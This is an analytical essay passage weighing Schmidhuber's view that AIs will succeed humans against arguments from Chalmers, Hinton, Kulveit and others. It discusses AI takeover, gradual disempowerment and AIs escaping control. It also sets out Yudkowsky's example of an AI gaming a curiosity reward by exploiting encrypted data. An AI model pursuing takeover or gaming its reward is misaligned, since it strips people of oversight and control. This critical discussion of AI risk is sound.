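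The argument is strong against a plan that requires everyone to build friendly AIs. But humans might be safe if friendly AIs were powerful enough to restrain the others, just as a country can be fairly safe even if some citizens break the law. Schmidhuber acknowledged on Reddit that the builder of a Gödel machine, which keeps its original goal, has a chance at the beginning to set it on the "right" path. He added that others would build machines with different goals and that some of these machines would "find a niche to survive".

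The argument also assumes that no AI wins before the competition begins. One reader of the 2011 interview thought this contradicted Schmidhuber's belief in very fast self-improvement. If the first superintelligence developed in days while its nearest rival was months behind, it might be able to prevent any rival from appearing. Another reader answered that the world is big and that an AI without robots could face many practical problems. Schmidhuber needs an answer like this one, because unless self-improvement is slow enough for many AIs to catch up, the first builder's choice of goal matters more than he allows.

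In his reply to commentators, Chalmers did not answer the survivor argument. He responded only to Schmidhuber's claim that Gödel machines were close to producing an intelligence explosion, and recommended caution about AI researchers' bold claims for their own designs. But some of his answers to other people apply to the survivor argument. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested building an "AI Nanny", a moderately superhuman AI that would prevent anyone from building more powerful ones until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready there would already be a smarter AI for it to control. This supports Schmidhuber's view that nobody will be able to control which AIs exist.

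Chalmers, however, concludes that someone will probably release a superhuman AI sooner or later, so it is better if the first one is benign. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed that humans protect themselves through contracts and laws, much as old people rely on the young to respect their property. Chalmers answered that humans may have too little to offer, and that AIs may have no reason to respect human law unless their values are enough like ours. He cited encounters between indigenous peoples and invaders as a warning.

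### Whether competition leaves room for humans

The survivor argument makes Schmidhuber's reassurance harder to believe. If competition determines which goals prevail, AIs will protect humans only if doing so helps them compete or requires very little of them. Schmidhuber said on Reddit that Earth's oxygen makes many robots rust, and he could hope that this leaves humans a niche. But engineers already know how to protect metal from oxygen, and AIs could learn this too.

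He has a better way to reconcile the two claims, which is that competition is slow to remove a habit that costs almost nothing. Imagine that 99 percent of AIs set aside a share *s* of their resources for humans, while 1 percent set aside nothing. The selfish AIs grow by 10 percent a year, and the others grow more slowly in proportion to what they give up. The selfish AIs will make up half of the total after this many years:

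years = ln 99 / ln[1.10 / (1 + 0.10 × (1 − s))]

| Share set aside for humans | Years until selfish AIs make up half |
|---|---|
| One half | About 100 |
| One tenth | About 500 |
| One hundredth | About 5,000 |
| Earth's share of the Sun's light | About 110 billion |

The last figure is about eight times the present age of the universe, and no population could keep growing at 10 percent for nearly that long. So if most AIs begin with even a slight concern for humans, and they only have to leave Earth its sunlight, competition alone would hardly affect that concern. The larger shares in the table are more realistic for the period when AIs still depend on Earth.

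This reconciliation has two weak points. First, AIs might lose their concern by accident, even if it put them at no disadvantage. If one copy in a million lost it in each generation and never regained it, half of all AIs would lack it after about 700,000 generations. Second, someone would have to give AIs this concern in the first place, because selection only preserves it.

Geoffrey Hinton, with whom Schmidhuber disputes credit for deep learning, says in News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* that AI companies should put as much effort into making AIs kind as into making them intelligent. He compares the current method, in which companies train an AI on everything and correct it afterwards, to painting over a rusty car. He would show an AI examples of bad behaviour only once it had learned enough about good behaviour to recognise them as bad. He also suggests that countries could share methods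 for making AI benevolent without revealing how their most intelligent systems work.

Hinton's plan doesn't require every AI to be friendly, so the survivor argument doesn't rule it out. Many of the users Schmidhuber has in mind would probably adopt methods for making AI benevolent if these were free and easy to use. But benevolent AIs might still behave differently in groups. The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff told Deutschlandfunk that efforts to make AIs follow human goals and moral rules had been "extremely successful", except in systems of many agents that set and pursue their own goals. Schmidhuber expects AIs to form systems much like these.

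### A catastrophe without deaths

Many of the warnings are about extinction, but an existential catastrophe can happen without anybody dying. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines existential risk in terms of threats to the potential of intelligent life from Earth, while Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it in terms of threats to humanity's potential.

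Whether human irrelevance qualifies as an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks of the AIs. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include AIs. Ord also counts new kinds of moral agents that humans create as part of humanity. If the galaxy were full of AIs with rich and happy lives, one could say under either definition that the AIs had fulfilled humanity's potential.

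But if the AIs had no experiences, the result could be a catastrophe even if billions of people lived safely on Earth. Bostrom describes a similar case in which machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness. Schmidhuber would probably deny that this applies to his AIs, since he told SRF that learning machines have had something like emotions and self-awareness for more than three decades. Few researchers would accept this as settled. His reply would also require that the AIs that spread have experiences, and those may not be the AIs that feel the most.

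If one counts only what humans themselves could have done, the loss is enormous. People who kept only Earth would lose nearly all of the Sun's energy and every other star. If, as Schmidhuber thinks, humans could never catch up, the loss would also be permanent. Ord's definition can include this too, since one of his categories is a world that nobody wants but that people can't escape because competition or the structure of society prevents them from changing it together.

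### Losing influence one step at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how humans could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AIs can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

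A government that collects 1,000 units of tax a year, 900 of them from wages, would lose most of its income in a general strike, so it has to listen to workers. After automation, it might collect 3,000 units, with only 100 from wages. The same strike would then cost it about 3 percent of its income. People might be richer than before, and they might still vote, but they would have lost one of their best means of putting pressure on the government if it began to ignore their votes.

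According to Kulveit and colleagues, such losses of influence reinforce each other. Voters can now use the state to restrain companies, and people with money can support newspapers that criticise the state. If people lose influence in all these areas at once, they can no longer use their influence in one to regain it in another. Companies and countries that refuse to hand decisions over to AI will fall behind those that agree to, so the process can continue even if almost everyone dislikes its direction.

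An anonymous expert quoted in the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* worried most about a smaller version of gradual disempowerment. The expert feared that people would become so dependent on AI that they lost their own mental abilities, as many can no longer find their way with a map. Each step in such a process makes life easier, which Schmidhuber says is the purpose of most AI research. His point about health and comfort therefore doesn't answer the concern about gradual disempowerment, because convenience helps drive it.

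The process may not go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies take particular care to please them. People could also own shares in the companies that run AIs, and use their own AIs to look after their interests. But pensioners are protected partly by workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and AIs would have no similar reason to protect humans. Owning shares would help only as long as courts and governments enforced property rights for people they no longer needed.

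This kind of disempowerment could happen whether the AIs were obedient, curious or indifferent to humans, and it could be complete before the first factory reached the asteroid belt. Schmidhuber usually focuses on the AIs, which competition takes away from Earth. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same kind of competition inside human institutions, decades or centuries before that expansion.

### Warnings that Schmidhuber accepts

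Schmidhuber's view of the far future is a reasonable answer to the fear that AIs will hate humans or want to enslave them. AIs that live among the asteroids would have little use for human slaves and no obvious reason to hate people. His view may also answer the fear that AIs will always need Earth's resources.

Schmidhuber's forecast for the year 3000 doesn't answer warnings about the next few years. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he lists new viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos an AI could cause just by talking to people. An AI wouldn't need space travel, or even robots, for most of these. Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio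 told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that the danger could come from people with bad goals or from AI itself.

Despite the argument over hydrogen bombs, Schmidhuber agrees with the people who issue these warnings on several points. He expects AI to surpass humans within decades, doubts that anyone can control it for long, and thinks that competition will decide its values. When SRF asked when AIs would replace us, he answered that nobody wants to replace us, just as humans haven't replaced ants. But in the same answer he said that humans, unlike ants, are now the main drivers of history, and that the history dominated by humans will probably end. People who warn of a permanent loss of human influence predict the same thing, which Schmidhuber calls the natural course of the world.

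## Whether human irrelevance is acceptable

Calling the end of human dominance the natural course of the world doesn't settle whether people should accept it, because a natural outcome can still be terrible. In the Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber's only judgment on humans' lack of a significant role is "But that's OK". He might be predicting that people will cope, consoling them for a loss nobody can prevent, approving of the loss, or recommending that people bring it about.

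Predicting human irrelevance, consoling people about it, approving of it and recommending it each need a different defence. The prediction only has to come true. Consolation is appropriate if nobody can avoid the loss. Approval requires a standard by which humans are better off, or by which something else matters more. Recommending irrelevance makes sense only if humans have a choice, so it is hard to reconcile with consoling them for a loss they can't avoid.

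### Predicting, consoling, approving, recommending

Schmidhuber has done all four. His plainest advice, given at the end of a 2012 talk in Lausanne transcribed as *When creative machines overtake man*, is not to think of humans and robots as opponents. The table sorts his best-known phrases by their main function.

| Phrase | Occasion | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| "not going to stay the crown of creation" | Keynote, 2017 | Predicting |
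| "we can still feel beauty" | Keynote, 2017 | Consoling |
| "a stepping stone (not the last one)" | Lausanne talk, 2012 | Predicting and consoling |
| "a privilege to witness its beginnings" | Essay, 2017 | Approving |
| "we should be delighted" | Telekom interview, 2017 | Approving and recommending |
| "Be content with that little role" | Lausanne talk, 2012 | Recommending |

In the keynote that TelecomTV reported, Schmidhuber predicts that humans will no longer be the "crown of creation". In the essay, he instead tells readers not to think of humans that way at all, advice they could follow even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. In the Deutsche Telekom interview, he adds that being at the summit of creation may not be desirable.

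Schmidhuber considers it a privilege to witness the beginnings of this process and to "contribute something" to it. Counting it a privilege to contribute shows that he approves of the process, which witnessing alone would not show. He told Deutsche Telekom that he has been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him, because he finds the work exciting and believes it is the natural next step for mankind.

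His recommendations are mostly about attitudes. When he tells people to "be content", he is advising them on how to feel about AI's expansion, not on whether to help it along. He seems to approve of the outcome and to want to console those who don't.

### The case for his attitude

Nothing guarantees humans a central place. By Schmidhuber's count, they have dominated history for about 40,000 years, roughly 0.001 percent of the time since life began. Well over 99 percent of the species that ever lived are extinct. Anyone who thinks human life is worthwhile only while humans are in charge will probably be disappointed eventually, with or without AI.

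People have also coped with losing status before. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin that humans are one branch of a large family of species. Few people today feel worse off for either. But Copernicus changed what people believed without changing their daily work, whereas superintelligent AIs would take over decisions that humans now make.

Small countries are a better comparison. Luxembourg has little influence on world affairs, yet its people live well and few of them seem to mind. If human irrelevance were like this, Schmidhuber would have a good case that it was acceptable. But Luxembourgers still govern Luxembourg, have a vote in the European Union, and have larger neighbours that honour their treaties with them. How acceptable irrelevance would be depends heavily on whether humans kept control of their own affairs.

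Taking part in something larger than oneself also has worth. The masons who laid the foundations of medieval cathedrals often knew they wouldn't live to see the roof, but their work was still just as worthwhile. Schmidhuber includes his own family in his prediction. He told the Lausanne audience that his daughters, born around 2000, could expect to see the year 2100 and would spend much of their lives in a world where the smartest things are artificial brains.

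Others in the field have described AIs as successors or descendants. In *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One* (2023), the writer Alberto Romero pairs Schmidhuber's advice with a talk by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who called succession to AI inevitable and said it "need not be viewed as bad". Romero also cites a 2015 remark by Sam Altman that superhuman AI might somehow become a descendant of humanity. But Altman listed this among the good outcomes and said he did not expect a good outcome by default, so he was much less confident than Schmidhuber and Sutton.

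The comparison with descendants is attractive because most parents are happy when their children surpass them, but parents usually also want their children to have good lives and hope to pass on some of their values. A mother whose son became enormously powerful, moved away and felt nothing for anyone might not consider him a success. Schmidhuber expects the AIs to move away and choose their own goals, so the comparison alone doesn't give us enough reason to be pleased for them.

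One such reason is that non-human minds may matter as much as human ones. If an AI can enjoy its life or suffer, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should make it matter less. A trillion AIs with lives as good as ours would outnumber the people alive today by more than a hundred to one, and anyone who adds up happiness across individuals would have to give them great weight.

This is a strong argument for caring about AIs, but a weaker one for accepting human irrelevance. The galaxy has room for both a trillion happy AIs and a self-governing Earth, and the AIs would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The argument would require humans to give way only if the AIs could not flourish otherwise, and Schmidhuber doesn't claim that they couldn't.

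### From a trend to a duty

In the Telekom interview, Schmidhuber reasons that AI is the natural next step and will take the universe to a higher level of complexity, so we should be delighted. The Scottish philosopher David Hume criticized arguments like this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He observed that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. A conclusion about what ought to be needs a premise that statements about what is the case don't contain.

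Schmidhuber's missing premise might be that people should welcome whatever continues a cosmic trend, but this premise has counterexamples. The best-established cosmic trend is the increase in entropy, and a house fire contributes to it, yet nobody is obliged to welcome the fire for that reason. The Sun is also slowly brightening, which will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, and few people would welcome that.

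Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist best known for defending Darwin, made a similar objection in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Some of his contemporaries wanted to base morality on evolution. Huxley accepted that sympathy had evolved, but he pointed out that cruelty had too, and that a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. Knowing where an impulse came from doesn't tell us whether to act on it. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, gives the example of hostility between groups. The participant writes that evolution gave people a tendency to work hardest when they have someone to fear and hate, and thinks most participants there would get rid of this tendency if they could.

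Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process rather than imitating it. In an introduction he added a year later, he compared civilisation to a garden, which survives only while the gardener keeps out the plants that would otherwise take over. He also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

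This warning applies to Schmidhuber's argument that only survivors promote their values. The argument is nearly a truism as a prediction about which values will have supporters, but it doesn't show that those values are right. If slave states had won every war since 1800 and everyone alive today approved of slavery, slavery would still be wrong.

Schmidhuber could answer that the only standards of right and wrong are those that survivors hold. Some philosophers would agree with him. But then "that's OK" only expresses his own attitude, which the survivors may not share, and someone appalled by human irrelevance isn't mistaken either.

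### A galaxy that nobody experiences

Schmidhuber's premise might instead be that complexity is good in itself. *Complexity of value* reprints the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, love, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods, but not complexity. (The article's title refers to the thesis that human values have many separate parts, not to the claim that complexity is valuable.) Some items, such as knowledge and beauty, often involve complex things, but Frankena lists beauty "in objects contemplated", which requires someone to contemplate them.

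The British philosopher G. E. Moore went further in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that the most beautiful world imaginable would be better than a world that was simply a heap of filth, even if nobody ever saw either. If unseen beauty has value, perhaps unseen complexity does too. But later in the book Moore judged the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty.

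In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an advanced society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth, but in which nobody is conscious and nothing has any welfare. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. By most measures, such a society could be as complex as a galaxy full of happy minds. Anyone who would still prefer the happy minds must value something besides complexity. Having no preference would mean accepting that a galaxy of unfeeling machinery could make up for the loss of everyone who has ever enjoyed anything.

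Such a future could come about without hostile AIs. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* describes the likely result of an AI that doesn't respect human values as perhaps "just a dull, boring loss". An AI that preserved only one of our values might be little better. The wiki's example is a badly designed AI that turns people into blobs in permanent sexual pleasure.

Schmidhuber has an answer to Bostrom, because he thinks consciousness comes with learning. In his 2008 paper on compression progress, he treats it as a by-product of data compression. An agent that records everything it sees will keep encountering itself, so it can save space by storing a single model of itself. Suppose a robot's own arm appears in 10,000 camera images, and describing the arm takes 500 bits each time, or 5 million bits in total. If the robot instead stores one model of its arm for 20,000 bits and uses 20 bits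 per image to record the arm's position, the total falls to 220,000 bits. Schmidhuber says we could call the robot self-aware when it uses its model of itself to plan or to explain what it sees.

This explains well why learning machines would come to represent themselves. If it also explains experience, a galaxy of learning machines without experience is impossible. But people dispute whether representing oneself is enough for experience. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps a map with its own position on it, and few people think it feels like anything to be one. A much richer self-model might produce experience, but the saving of 4.78 million bits doesn't show that it does.

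When Deutsche Telekom's interviewer said that robots don't get hungry, Schmidhuber objected that they do, since they have to secure their battery supply, and that none of them want to feel pain. In a learning robot, "pain" is a signal, such as one from a bump, that the robot learns to avoid. If such signals don't involve any suffering, Schmidhuber hasn't answered Bostrom. If they do, the galaxy he predicts could contain an enormous amount of suffering, because he expects every AI in it to struggle continually to survive under intense competition. For the outcome to be good, then, our successors would need not only to have feelings but also to feel more good than bad.

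His theory also ties consciousness to learning, and many of the machines in his forecast might not need to learn. A factory that inherits finished software could mine, smelt and copy itself for a million years without learning a shorter description of anything.

### Encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber's own theory offers another possible standard of value, how much minds learn. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, a LessWrong article about goals with unexpected best solutions, he argued at the 2009 Singularity Summit that the best and most moral utility function for an AI would be its gain in compressing what it senses. He gave the attractive examples of scientists and artists, who both find new regularities. During questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an AI with this goal would gain more by building machines that encrypt very regular data and then reveal the key.

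Suppose such a machine picks a random 128-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million zeros and shows the AI the result. The result looks random to the AI, so it has to store all million bits. Then the machine reveals the key. The AI can now replace the stream with the key and a short instruction, which together might take 200 bits if it already has the encryption method. This saves 999,800 bits, and the machine can repeat the process with a new key.

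The stream always had a short description. With unlimited time, the AI could have found it by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, so it gets the reward only because real computers are limited. An AI that studied the stars would have to work for each new regularity, while the machine could supply one every second. If compression progress were the measure of value, a galaxy full of these machines, where nobody ever discovered anything except more keys, would be better than one full of science and music.

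One of Schmidhuber's replies is that his agents can also receive external rewards, so a penalty could make the machines unattractive. But the moral judgment would then come from the penalty, and someone would have to decide what to penalize.

A more interesting reply comes from *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), which Schmidhuber wrote with his colleague Vincent Herrmann. The paper distinguishes three cases when an agent meets a new object. The object may be random noise. It may contain a pattern of its own, which gives "immediate but local" progress. Or it may fit together with what the agent already knows, so that the object makes old data easier to describe, or the reverse. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider this last case the most interesting. A newly unlocked row of zeros is local progress at best, because it teaches the agent nothing about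 the rest of the world. An agent that valued only discoveries improving its whole model would seem to have no use for Yudkowsky's machine.

But someone could redesign the machine to get around this. It could show the agent a million zeros every day for 1,000 days, always encrypted with the same key, and then reveal the key. That small key would let the agent shorten its record of the past by about a billion bits. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's terms, this would be a spectacular case of new information unlocking old data.

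Schmidhuber and Herrmann's method of predicting progress wouldn't detect the trick either. In *Position*, a set of conference slides, they define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further engagement. The agent's expectation of another breakthrough should fall exponentially with the time since its last one. They found the same pattern in tests on three simple kinds of computing system. This rule is sensible for an agent that might otherwise spend years on noise. But with a machine that reveals a key every second, the agent would never go long without a breakthrough, so it would rate the machine as highly interesting.

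Schmidhuber's best reply is probably that compression progress is meant to help a learner choose what to study, not to measure how good the world is. The 2026 paper uses it that way, to help self-improving systems choose their next problem. This protects his theory of curiosity from Yudkowsky's objection, but it also means we can't use the theory to judge whether to welcome the AIs' future. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also write that AIs and humans needn't get learning progress from the same things, and that general intelligences will only "perhaps" come to share an idea of what is interesting. People may therefore be unable to recognise any value in what the AIs achieve.

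Almost any simple goal goes wrong when something pursues it to the limit. A machine told to maximise human smiles, for example, might paralyse faces. This point could be used to defend Schmidhuber, but it supports Yudkowsky's wider conclusion. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) recommends that AIs learn and inherit human values in detail, because no short formula will do. Schmidhuber co-edited the volume in which the paper appeared.

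### People who object

Even if Schmidhuber found a standard by which the outcome was good, the outcome would still affect people who reject that standard. When advised to be content, Romero says that he is "team human" and can't be. He may be wrong about what would be best for the universe, but we don't usually think that being right about what is best for other people entitles someone to impose it on them. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would clearly help.

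It would be unreasonable to require everyone's consent to a new technology, since one objector out of eight billion shouldn't be able to veto a cure for cancer. Nobody voted on the printing press, but people who disliked its effects could respond later by writing their own books or changing the law. If Schmidhuber is right that humans could never catch up with AIs, they would have no such chance after losing their influence, so there is more reason to ask them first.

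The AIs that would exist without a delay might also object to one. Some philosophers think we have a reason to create beings who could have good lives. But most people don't think a couple wrongs anyone by having no children, and by that standard the AIs would have a claim on us only once they existed.

Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a practical way to share the decision. According to News.at, he wants an agency that approves AI systems much as regulators approve medicines and keeps dangerous chatbots off the market, whichever country they come from. A medicines regulator doesn't ask each citizen, but manufacturers must convince it that a drug is safe enough before they can sell it. Hinton speaks of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, though he admits the number has no firm statistical basis. He also thinks that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing, which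 assumes that they still have something to decide.

Even if Schmidhuber is right that someone will eventually build a superintelligence, the question of consent remains. Murder is wrong even though everyone dies eventually. Or suppose ten siblings own a farm, and one sells it without asking the others because the growing city will expand onto the land anyway. He may be right about the city, but the others could have had opinions about the buyer, the price and the date.

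The date of an AI takeover matters a great deal in itself. About 60 million people die each year, so a delay of 20 years would let more than a billion people finish their lives before AIs took over. It might also deprive some of them of medical treatments that would have extended their lives. People will weigh these effects differently, and whoever decides not to delay makes the choice for all of them.

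Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. If all of a bank's depositors expect it to collapse, they withdraw their money and it does collapse. Similarly, if every AI company believes its rivals will build superintelligence regardless, each has a reason to hurry. A speaker who tells the public that the result is certain also gives people less reason to ask their governments for a different one.

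Not everyone who wants more time wants humans to stay in charge forever. In the discussion of *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, one commenter concedes that no path can guarantee a good result, and suggests working toward a good future in steps. A large project might first learn to run human brains as software. These emulated people could then think a great deal about ethics in a short time, before anyone made an irreversible decision. Schmidhuber expects competition with AIs to change such people beyond recognition, so someone would have to hold that competition back until they had finished.

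In his Lausanne talk, Schmidhuber himself complained that hardly any politician had noticed what was coming. He compared it to water lilies that double their coverage of a pond every day, but that people notice only a few days before the pond is full. Five days before it is full, the lilies cover about 3 percent of the water. If AI develops like that, people who might object have to hear about it and have their say while it still seems minor. The advice to be content would encourage them to let that time pass.
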